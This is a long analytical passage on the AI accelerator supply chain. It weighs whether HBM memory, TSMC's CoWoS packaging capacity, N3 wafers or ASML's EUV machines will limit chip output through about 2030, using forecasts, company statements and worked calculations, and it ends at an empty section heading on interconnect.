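SK Hynix has also pushed back the date when it expects the shortage to end. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later it expected memory in general to be short through 2030. The revision may be honest, since demand grew faster than the company had planned for, but the forecast moved by three years in one year and could easily move again.

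The contracts are better evidence than the speeches. Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements backed by $32 billion in cash advances and other financial commitments, TuttoTech reported. Many run for five years, and some include take-or-pay clauses, which make customers pay for the agreed volume even if they no longer want it. SK Hynix takes deposits. Customers who accept such terms probably expect memory to stay scarce. They could be wrong, in which case the contracts would shift some of the makers' losses to them. Mehrotra says the contracts give Micron the confidence to plan new factories, so they may also help end the shortage.

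SK Hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from selling part of a successful investment in another chipmaker. It therefore isn't short of money to build with. It is probably both unable to add usable factory space any faster, as it says, and wary of building too much. It plans to raise its investment significantly in 2027.

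Independent analysts disagree with memory makers about the next two years. In September, the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). In late November, TrendForce's main scenario was that memory prices would stabilise in mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, 2026). TrendForce cited weak consumer sales and Chinese cloud companies that had started to reduce their demand for server DRAM. A month earlier, however, Korea JoongAng Daily had relayed reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term supply, in some cases to 2035. These companies may be buying less at today's prices while trying to secure memory for later.

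Even if TrendForce is right about prices, HBM could keep limiting the supply of accelerators. Cheaper ordinary DRAM would give makers a reason to put more wafers into HBM again, but those wafers would still have to go through the stacking lines and pass the speed tests. The shortage might therefore ease for PC buyers in 2028, some months before it eases for accelerator companies.

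## The view that packaging will still limit output, and the ways to expand it

On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei was asked about Intel, whose rival packaging method was attracting interest. He replied that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. He also said on the call that he welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

More packaging at Intel can raise TSMC's wafer sales only if some customers could get more wafers than they can get packaged, so Wei's answer is better evidence than the usual claim that a product is sold out. But it was also a tactful answer to a question about a competitor, and he gave no figures.

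### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

The main reason to expect a lasting shortage is that packages keep growing. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can print, called the reticle size, is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A single logic die can't exceed this size, but the wiring layer under the dies and memory can, because TSMC prints or assembles it in sections.

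Engineers therefore give the size of this layer in reticles. About 3.3 reticles is enough for two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, as in Blackwell. By October 2026 TSMC was producing 5-reticle packages in volume and developing 9- and 14-reticle versions, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

The table shows how many of these layers would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, assuming square packages, straight cuts across the whole wafer and an unusable rim of 3 millimetres. The counts are calculated and are not TSMC's figures. The last column gives the count for a square panel of the same width, which is relevant to one of the alternatives below.

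| Package size, in reticles | Side of the square | Packages per wafer | Total package area per wafer, in reticles | Packages per square panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 53.2 mm | 16 | 53 | 25 |
| 5 | 65.5 mm | 12 | 60 | 16 |
| 9 | 87.9 mm | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 14 | 109.6 mm | 2 | 28 | 4 |

100,000 wafers yield 1.6 million packages at 3.3 reticles each, but only 500,000 at 9 reticles. A company that doubled its capacity while its customers moved from the smaller size to the larger would ship fewer packages than before.

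But buyers want computing power, and a larger package has room for more of it. Compared with a wafer of 3.3-reticle packages, a wafer of 5-reticle packages holds slightly more total package area, and a wafer of 9-reticle packages holds only about 15% less. The growth in package size up to 2026 therefore can't explain much of the shortage. The loss becomes serious at 14 reticles, where it reaches nearly half.

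The number that fit on a wafer depends on their shape. Only nine squares of 5.5 reticles would fit instead of twelve, so designers have good reason to choose dimensions that suit the wafer. Larger packages also fail more often. If each reticle of area had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 97% of 3.3-reticle packages would work but only 91% of 9-reticle ones, and each failure of a larger package would destroy more memory.

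### TSMC's capacity and its plans

Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* uses figures from TrendForce and the industry website SemiWiki for TSMC's capacity at the end of each year from 2023 to 2025. Later figures are forecasts, mostly from the Taiwanese press and its unnamed sources. The 2026 figure is from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The lower 2027 figure is from Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* and the higher one is from Tom's Hardware. The 2028 plan is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

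| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026, forecast | 120,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027, forecast | 200,000 to 227,000 |
| 2028, plan | 260,000 |

At its May 2026 symposium, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reported, which is an increase of at least about nineteenfold. As a rough check, if capacity is 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it was no more than about 10,600 in 2022, which fits the figure for the end of 2023.

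Forecasts of TSMC's packaging capacity have risen quickly. In June 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publisher, expected TSMC to have capacity for 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, partly because it thought growth in Nvidia's shipments would slow. Estimates made in 2026 for the same date are mostly around 130,000, almost 50% higher. So TSMC seems to have added more than 40,000 wafers a month to its plans for a date only 18 months after the DIGITIMES forecast.

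DIGITIMES also forecasts that TSMC's customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers in January to between 200,000 and 227,000 in December, it will average 165,000 to 179,000. TSMC would then be 1% to 8% short of demand.

This gap is smaller than Wei's language suggests. But the demand forecast may already allow for shortages of wafers and memory. If so, customers would want more packaging if they could get the parts. DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. Dividing TSMC's share of the accelerators by the number of wafers gives about ten packages per wafer. Some of the wafers will go to other products, so the true figure is probably a little higher, close to the twelve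 calculated above for 5 reticles.

### Where more packaging could come from

#### New TSMC plants

TSMC's own plants will probably provide most of the increase. The company had begun moving equipment into two of them, AP7 in Chiayi and AP8 in the Southern Taiwan Science Park, when capacity was still 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, according to a newspaper report relayed by TrendForce. TSMC also plans 13 more wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan and others in Arizona, but has not said how many will be packaging plants.

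Equipment is the main obstacle over the next year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported in July that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive. Toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. A TSMC executive said the company's overall estimate of the equipment it needed had by then risen to 1.9 times the original. TSMC later stopped haggling over the price of that year's tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Wei said test equipment was also scarce because some products needed far more testing than before.

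A tool that TSMC orders in January may therefore arrive between August and October, and workers still have to install and tune it. The process is slow enough to cause a shortage within a year, but much faster than building a wafer factory.

TSMC is also outsourcing part of the packaging process. In October GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, agreed to make silicon wiring layers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year contract worth $2 billion. GlobalFoundries plans to increase production in the first half of 2028. TSMC or another company will still have to attach the dies and memory.

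#### ASE, SPIL and Amkor

ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor package and test chips that other companies make. Nvidia has already used Amkor for H200s meant for China, as Chiam and colleagues reported. In 2027, however, they will probably help most by taking over server processors (CPUs), which have started to need the same kind of packaging as AI chips.

TSMC gives accelerators priority on its CoWoS lines, and CPU orders are moving elsewhere, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). The largest of these orders are for AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. Each order that moves frees CoWoS capacity at TSMC, so accelerator output can rise even if no accelerator changes packager.

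DIGITIMES forecasts that ASE, including SPIL, will have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and Amkor 20,000. It expects customers to need 466,000 wafers from them in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. That implies they packaged only about 85,000 in 2026, or 7,000 a month. TrendForce's June article relayed a far higher estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new outsourced capacity. Perhaps that figure includes lines that do only part of the work, or lines that had no orders yet. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the sum of that figure and TSMC's capacity as available for accelerators.

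Design work is an obstacle to using more packaging suppliers. ASE, SPIL and Amkor each have their own version of the technology, and AMD plans to use all three, along with TSMC's CoWoS-L, for its Venice processor. AMD's engineers will have to design and test the same processor for four kinds of package.

#### Intel's EMIB

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) replaces the large wiring layer with small pieces of silicon set into the substrate only where two dies exchange data. This avoids much of the waste from cutting large squares out of a round wafer.

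聯合新聞網 reported that Amazon plans to use one version of EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and that Google plans to use another, EMIB-T, for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. Both companies can keep buying their logic wafers from TSMC, so Wei could welcome the arrangement.

Intel hasn't yet shown that it can make very large packages in volume. Wei said in October that he believed no other company was producing 5-reticle packages in volume. He has an interest in saying so, but Google's date also suggests that EMIB-T won't help much before 2028.

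#### Panels instead of wafers

A rectangular panel wastes less space at the edges than a round wafer. In the table above, the square panel has 27% more area than the wafer but holds 80% more 9-reticle packages. TSMC calls its panel-based packaging CoPoS, for chip-on-panel-on-substrate.

TrendForce reported in June that TSMC had set up a CoPoS development line in 2025 and planned to start pilot production in mid-2027. TrendForce expected Nvidia's Feynman generation to use CoPoS first, with full production between 2028 and 2029. Wei told analysts in July that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS would take about another year to mature. He didn't name the alternative, but the timing matches TSMC's plan for CoPoS.

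CoPoS, TSMC's panel-based packaging method, is unlikely to relieve a shortage in 2027. Panels need different handling equipment from round wafers, so TSMC can't just run them on its existing lines. Powertech, another Taiwanese packaging company, may have its own panel method ready sooner, and AMD plans to use it for some Venice CPUs in the second half of 2027.

#### Substrates and glass cloth

Large packages from any of these suppliers need a good substrate, so a shortage could hold back all of the suppliers at once. The best substrates contain T-glass cloth. The glass expands very little when heated, which helps keep large packages from warping. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* identifies the Japanese company Nittobo as effectively the only approved supplier of the top grade. Substrate makers expected a T-glass shortfall of 10 to 20%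 in 2026, and Nittobo won't ship from its new capacity until 2027.

The Borecraft article is a weak source because it is a blog post drafted with AI assistance. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) is better evidence. It reports that Nvidia reserved T-glass and substrates early, while Google's growth suffered because it secured critical components late. Kress's request in November for more substrates also suggests that substrates are scarce. EMIB could make this problem worse because it moves more of the difficult work into the substrate.

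### Why full packaging lines don't identify the limit

Packaging capacity is cheaper to add than wafer capacity. In July TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capacity in 2026, with 70 to 80% going to advanced wafer processes and 10 to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Packaging would therefore get less than $13 billion, and advanced wafers at least $42 billion. Wei said that TSMC moves money between the two to buy whichever tools are the bottleneck, so a packaging shortage shouldn't hold up the more expensive wafers for long.

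Most forecasters expect the shortage to ease somewhat. TrendForce's own analysts predicted in April that the severe shortage would begin to ease slightly by 2027, as orders moved to other suppliers and TSMC increased CoWoS capacity by over 60%. A better-known forecast has the gap shrinking from 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, but TrendForce's news service took it from a Taiwanese newspaper quoting institutional investors, so it is less independent than it looks. In October TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, promised to ensure sufficient CoWoS capacity for customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

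Chiam and colleagues made a more fundamental objection in March. They argued that TSMC decides how much CoWoS capacity to build based on how many N3 wafers it will have, since packaging lines are useless without wafers to package. They considered wafers the main bottleneck and packaging tight but easing.

If they are right, we learn very little from full packaging lines. Suppose TSMC expects to have wafers for 180,000 accelerators a month and builds exactly enough packaging for them. The lines will run at full capacity and customers will ask for more, but another line would not raise output. Now suppose TSMC has wafers for 220,000 accelerators a month and packaging for 180,000. The lines will look the same, but another one would raise output.

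In the second case, unlike the first, TSMC would accumulate enough unpackaged dies for 40,000 accelerators every month unless it cut wafer production. Dies did accumulate in 2023, when TSMC stored almost finished H100 wafers. TSMC's accounts for 2026 show no obvious sign of this. Its inventory rose to 87 days' worth in the second quarter, which TSMC attributed to its new 2-nanometre process, and fell to 82 days in the third. These figures cover everything TSMC makes, so a stock of accelerator dies might not show up in them, but a very large one probably would.

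TSMC's targets are also consistent with joint planning. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its targets to 165,000 N3 wafers and 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips to take 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. That would provide over 40% more N3 wafers for AI even if total N3 output did not grow. The forecasts above imply that CoWoS capacity will grow by 54 to 75% in 2027, which is reasonable if N3 output also grows. However, TSMC would also raise both targets if it simply expected more demand.

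The argument fits 2026 less well than 2027. Blackwell uses an older process than N3, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026. The supply of N3 wafers therefore didn't determine how many packages Nvidia needed that year. CPUs have also added demand that TSMC may not have planned for. That demand could be why Wei called packaging a limit four months after Chiam and colleagues had described it as easing.

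Chen described simultaneous shortages of N3, N2 and CoWoS in September. We should expect this when one company plans all three together and demand exceeds its plans, so reports like this don't show which shortage it would help most to fix.

### What would make packaging the limit again

If TSMC has sized its packaging capacity to the wafer supply it expects, packaging will become the limit when more wafers arrive. A collapse in phone sales could cause this, because TSMC can switch existing N3 capacity from phone chips to accelerators without building anything. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At twelve packages per wafer, those GPUs would need about 58,000 CoWoS wafers, or nearly 5,000 a month for a year. That is about 4% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, but if its packaging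 lines are already full, TSMC may have to wait eight months for the tools to expand them.

A delay at the outsourcers would be more serious. DIGITIMES expects them to package 466,000 wafers in 2027, equal to more than a fifth of expected demand at TSMC. To do so, they would have to package 5.5 times as much as in 2026, including several types of package that are new to volume production. If they fall behind, AMD and Nvidia will want TSMC to package more of their CPUs, which will compete with accelerators for capacity. TSMC could keep giving accelerators priority, but Nvidia needs Vera CPUs to complete its Rubin racks.

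In 2028 the greater risk is the size of the packages. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much memory as its predecessor, Rubin, which requires a larger package. If Nvidia and others move to 9-reticle packages before TSMC can make them on panels, they will get only five from each wafer. TSMC's planned 260,000 wafers a month would then provide 1.3 million packages, fewer than the 1.56 million that 130,000 wafers could provide at 5 reticles. Each package would do more computation, but the total package area would be only 50% larger from twice as many wafers.

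## The view that leading-edge wafers and lithography machines become the limit

Chiam and colleagues think that TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match the N3 wafers it expects to make, and that it can't make enough of those wafers in 2026 or 2027 because it lacks cleanroom space. Patel, whose firm published their article, thinks that once TSMC and its rivals have put up more buildings, they will run short of EUV machines, probably in 2028 or 2029.

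A shortage of EUV machines would be harder to fix because only ASML sells them. A company with enough money can build a factory in two or three years, but it can't install machines that ASML hasn't made.

### How AI chips filled the N3 lines

Until 2025, phone and PC companies bought most N3 wafers. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and Meta's MTIA accelerators all use N3 or are moving to it. AMD uses N3 for the MI350 and for the supporting dies of the MI400, whose compute dies are N2. Accelerators also need other N3 chips, including the Vera CPUs that direct Rubin GPUs, the switches that connect GPUs within and between racks, and the signal processors in the newest optical transceivers.

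Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI chips of all these kinds would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone makers are giving up N3 partly because their newest designs are moving to N2 and partly because they can't get all the wafers they want.

As AI's share rises, a soft constraint becomes a hard one. Companies that outbid everyone else can only take what the others have. In 2026 the others have about 40% of N3 output, so AI companies could in principle increase their supply by two-thirds. In 2027 only 14% would be left, enough for an increase of 16%. In 2025, by contrast, the four big accelerator designers used about 12% of 3- to 5-nanometre output, by Epoch AI's estimate, and had room to grow eightfold. (The 12% covers more processes and leaves out CPUs and network chips, so the change since then is smaller than it looks.)

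If TSMC makes an average of 165,000 N3 wafers a month in 2027, the target that IDC's Zeng reported in March, AI's 86% share would be 1.7 million wafers that year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 31 gigawatts. The remaining wafers would add about 5 gigawatts if they also went to AI. This estimate is rough because Google's and Amazon's chips need different amounts of silicon from Nvidia's.

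Google seems to have run into this limit already, despite being one of the world's richest companies. According to Patel, it asked TSMC for more wafers late in 2025, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data and may have some details wrong.

Still, N3 output was growing quickly in 2026. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 30% in the second quarter to 33% in the third, while the company's total revenue rose 16%, so N3 revenue rose by about 28%. Prices and shipment timing may explain some of that, but TSMC was almost certainly making more wafers. Its 5-nanometre revenue fell slightly, which fits with its conversion of 5-nanometre tools to N3. Chiam and colleagues had expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above rated capacity in the second half of the year, partly by moving some production steps to other factories.

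### How many wafers phones could release

Phone companies were due to receive about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated what accelerator companies could do with some of them. The last column shows the wafers in gigawatts, converted using Patel's method.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Gigawatts of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
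| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million | 0.4 |
| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million | 2.0 |

The 25% case works out to about six GPUs per wafer, although a wafer holds dozens of dies. The estimate probably allows for defective dies and for the CPUs and switches that go with each GPU.

Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026, so even the 25% case would increase supply by at most a tenth. The 25% case is also extreme. In March the phone companies had placed orders expecting sales to grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would fall by a little over 10%. A 15% fall in N3 orders would leave TSMC with about 66,000 spare wafers, enough for some 400,000 Rubin GPUs.

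TSMC's results show little sign of a collapse in phone orders. Its smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026. But new phones usually come out around then, and some of the growth came from N2, so phone companies may still have bought fewer N3 wafers. On the October call, Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027.

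Not every spare wafer would go to an accelerator. Patel says TSMC prefers to allocate wafers to CPUs because it sees that business as steadier. Amazon, for example, finds it easier to get N3 wafers for its Graviton CPU than for its Trainium accelerator. Wei said on TSMC's July call that the company was working with customers to balance CPUs and accelerators.

### TSMC's factory plans

In January, TSMC planned a 2026 budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, which it later raised to $60 billion to $64 billion. Focus Taiwan reported that the company kept the higher budget unchanged in October. Analysts expect another large increase in 2027. Bloomberg's average forecast is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion.

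These were the main additions as of October 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's record of TSMC's call that month. TSMC added the later Tainan factory to its earlier plans because of customer demand.

| Process | Site | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| N3 | Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| N3 | Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
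| N3 | Japan, second factory | 2028 |
| N2 | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Since late 2025; annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027 |

A new factory takes one to two years to reach full output, so the two N3 factories that open in 2027 will add most of their supply in 2028 and later. N2 can help sooner, because each phone chip that moves there frees N3 capacity for other chips. Accelerators will later move to N2 as well, which should ease the pressure on N3 but will put them in competition with phones again. A14, the process after N2, is due to enter volume production in 2028.

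Wei still didn't think the shortage was about to end. When an analyst asked him in July whether demand for N3 and newer processes exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50%, he wouldn't give a number but called it "a very big gap". *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that he said in October that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. He had some reason to play the shortage down, since customers who expect it to last may take their designs to Samsung or Intel.

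TSMC could carry out its expansion plans perfectly and still leave its customers short, because it bases those plans on the buildings and tools it expects to get. A shortage is therefore compatible with what its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July, that the company did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to the plans. Huang was more guarded in October, when he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply and said that TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance.

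### The EUV calculation

A chipmaker builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, then directs it with a series of extremely precise mirrors. One exposure of a whole wafer is called a pass, and an N3 wafer needs about 70 passes, of which about 20 use EUV. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can do the rest.

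Patel's estimate of the ceiling starts from the wafers in one gigawatt of Rubin:

1. The 55,000 N3 wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in total. The 5-nanometre and memory wafers bring this to about 2 million passes.
2. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 591,000 passes.
3. Two million divided by 591,000 is 3.4, which he rounds to 3.5 machines per gigawatt.
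4. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. He expected ASML to add 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700.
5. If all 700 worked on AI chips, they could support 700 / 3.5, or 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

Nearly half of the 2 million passes are for chips not made on N3, and most of those passes must be for memory, because a gigawatt takes far more DRAM wafers than 5-nanometre wafers. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore slow the expansion of memory as well as logic. Memory makers are already buying more of these machines. ASML expected its system sales in 2026 to grow by more than 75% for memory and more than 25% for advanced logic, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

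Money isn't the main obstacle to getting more lithography machines. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing they make possible costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could afford to pay several times as much for the machines if that would get them more.

### What the 200 gigawatts depends on

The table repeats the calculation with different average speeds and different shares of machine time going to AI. It still assumes 700 machines, 90% running time and 2 million passes per gigawatt. The results are in gigawatts a year.

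| Wafers an hour | All for AI | Half for AI | A quarter for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 138 | 69 | 34 |
| 75 | 207 | 103 | 52 |
| 100 | 276 | 138 | 69 |
| 150 | 414 | 207 | 103 |
| 230 | 635 | 317 | 159 |

The bottom row uses the rated speed of the NXE:3800E, ASML's current standard machine, which is about three times the speed Patel assumes. Some difference is reasonable, because many installed machines are older and slower, and a rated speed is closer to what a machine can do under good conditions than to its everyday output in a factory. But Patel doesn't explain his figure of 75, and he said he was ignoring improvements in throughput for simplicity. If the true average were 100, the ceiling would rise by a third.

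AI's share of the machines is just as uncertain, but we can estimate it roughly. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts in 2026 would occupy about 68 machines, a quarter of those in use. If other users keep the 205 or so that they have and AI gets every new one, AI chips would have about 495 of the 700 machines, enough for roughly 145 gigawatts a year. This seems a better guide to the limit around 2030 than 200 gigawatts, since it leaves some machines to make chips for phones and PCs.

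Buyers say they want more than that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Elon Musk wants to launch 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as Altman. These add up to roughly 256 gigawatts a year, more than even the 200-gigawatt ceiling.

These ambitions overlap, however, and few of them are firm orders. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Google, for example, so adding their needs together probably counts some chips twice. The lithography machines available for AI could comfortably make enough chips for Altman's 52 gigawatts. They could also make enough for Musk's 100 gigawatts, but not if Anthropic and Google also got the chips they want.

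Past growth offers another way to check whether the ceiling will matter. To go from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 145 in 2030, annual additions would have to grow by about 64% a year. That is fast, but slower than the growth TSMC forecasts for its CoWoS capacity up to 2027. (The 20 gigawatts covers only the United States, so the growth needed worldwide is somewhat lower.)

Chipmakers should have 400 to 450 EUV machines at the start of 2028. If non-AI users still kept about 205 of them, the rest could support 58 to 72 gigawatts of new AI capacity. Additions would have to grow by 70 to 90% a year from 2026 to reach that level, so a shortage of machines is more plausible in 2029 or 2030 than in 2028.

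Computing power can also grow under a fixed limit in gigawatts. If a later chip does twice as much work per watt with the same number of EUV passes, each gigawatt provides twice as much computing power. The number of passes can change too. TSMC's N3E, the version of N3 that attracted most customers, needs far fewer EUV layers than the original, and future processes could raise or lower the number.

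### What ASML can deliver

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In early 2026 it planned at least 60 for that year and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July it had capacity for about 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into adding another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

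So ASML may reach in 2028 the output that Patel thought it could barely manage by 2030. If it makes 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030. But machines that arrive in 2030 will add very little to that year's supply, because it takes months to install a machine and then to turn wafers into accelerators. Without them there are 620 to 670, enough for 183 to 198 gigawatts if all of them worked on AI chips. This delay almost offsets the higher output, so Patel's forecast changes little.

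Faster machines could change the answer more. In April ASML (2026) said it had raised the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour and expected 260 from its successor, the NXE:3800F. It plans to reach 330 by 2031 with a more powerful light source. Going from 230 to 260 is a 13% gain. If every machine in a fleet of 700 improved that much, the added capacity would equal 91 more machines, which is more than ASML plans to build in 2027.

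The new model won't speed up the machines already in factories, but ASML also sells upgrades for those. The upgrades are probably the strongest objection to a fixed ceiling, because they add capacity without new floor space and customers are buying more than ASML expected. Revenue from service and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026 was about €400 million above ASML's guidance, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

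ASML nonetheless expects a shortage. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reported that some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030.

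ASML gains by telling customers to order early, and customers who fear a shortage may ask for more machines than they need. But ASML had already committed to a large expansion when it made this statement, and it now has to spend more or disappoint its buyers. TSMC's plans are also consistent with a shortage. By Patel's numbers, a factory that makes 30,000 N3 wafers a month (a size chosen for illustration) needs about 12 EUV machines. Four such factories would need 49, more than half of what ASML plans to build in 2027, and N2 production and memory makers need machines too.

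Patel gives good reasons why ASML can't simply double its output. Each machine needs about 18 special mirrors, so 65 machines need almost 1,200, and he guesses that Carl Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on them. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and other parts come from thousands of smaller suppliers. All these suppliers would have to expand at about the same time. But much of this only limits how quickly ASML can expand. Suppliers that start hiring and building in 2026 can deliver more by 2029, and ASML's July plan suggests that some have started.

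### Older processes and other chipmakers

If N3 wafers or EUV machines run short, accelerator companies could go back to an older process. Chinese manufacturers make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using several DUV exposures in place of one EUV exposure. Patel thinks companies may return to older processes if computing becomes valuable enough, but not on a large scale, because the chips would cost more to run and perform much worse.

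Patel's main evidence is less convincing than it sounds. He says that at one common response speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run certain models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips. But TSMC makes both on its 5-nanometre family of processes, so most of that gap must come from better chip design, networking and software. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts this, but says other improvements depend on fitting more circuits onto each chip, since data moves much faster within a chip than between chips.

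The need for memory is a better reason to doubt that old processes will help much. A 7-nanometre accelerator would still need HBM and advanced packaging, and it would do less computation with them than a newer chip. As long as memory and packaging are also scarce, accelerator companies will want to use them in the best chips they can get.

Older factories can help more by doing part of the work for newer chips. About 50 of the 70 patterning steps on an N3 wafer don't need EUV. TSMC already shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, so it can get more N3 wafers from the same EUV machines and cleanrooms.

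Samsung and Intel could relieve a shortage of TSMC's wafers. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though TSMC will make them too, and it has started to supply chips for Nvidia's data-centre products, according to Chiam and colleagues. Other customers can't switch quickly. Wei told analysts in July that it takes about five years to learn a new process, design for it and reach full production. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving TSMC, but a company that began moving an N3 design in 2026 would still probably not get many chips from it before 2029.

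Neither company can raise the limit set by EUV machines, because both use ASML's machines and Patel's count already includes theirs. At most, they could make better use of idle machines. Terafab, the chip factory project that Tesla and SpaceX have started, wouldn't add to the supply of machines either. TSMC is discussing whether it could use and run Terafab's capacity, which might save it some construction time. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers.

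High-NA EUV, ASML's more precise and more expensive type of machine, may modestly ease the lithography limit for Intel. Intel has approved High-NA for some layers of its 18A process, which increases the output of its existing equipment, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM in 2028, which could free some standard machines for logic if Samsung doesn't need them to make more memory.

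TSMC won't adopt High-NA lithography machines until 2030. These machines can expose only half the usual area at a time, which is awkward for accelerators because their dies often nearly fill the usual area. TSMC plans to introduce larger masks in 2031, which should help, but too late to affect chip supply this decade.

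## The view that the links between chips are the limit

In November 2026 Marvell, which designs networking chips, agreed to buy the laser maker Lumentum for $115 billion, including debt. Mint's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (2026) described the deal as a bet that demand for optical parts will keep exceeding supply. According to The Indian Express' *Driven by AI boom, chipmakers announce $115 billion merger*, the companies said they made the deal because AI needs far more computing power than one chip can provide, so chips have to work together over fast links.

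Interconnect could be the binding constraint on how many accelerators go into service each year only if parts such as lasers or switches run short, because companies may then be unable to install the accelerators. Slow links are a separate problem that reduces how much work accelerators do once installed.

### How slow links waste computing power

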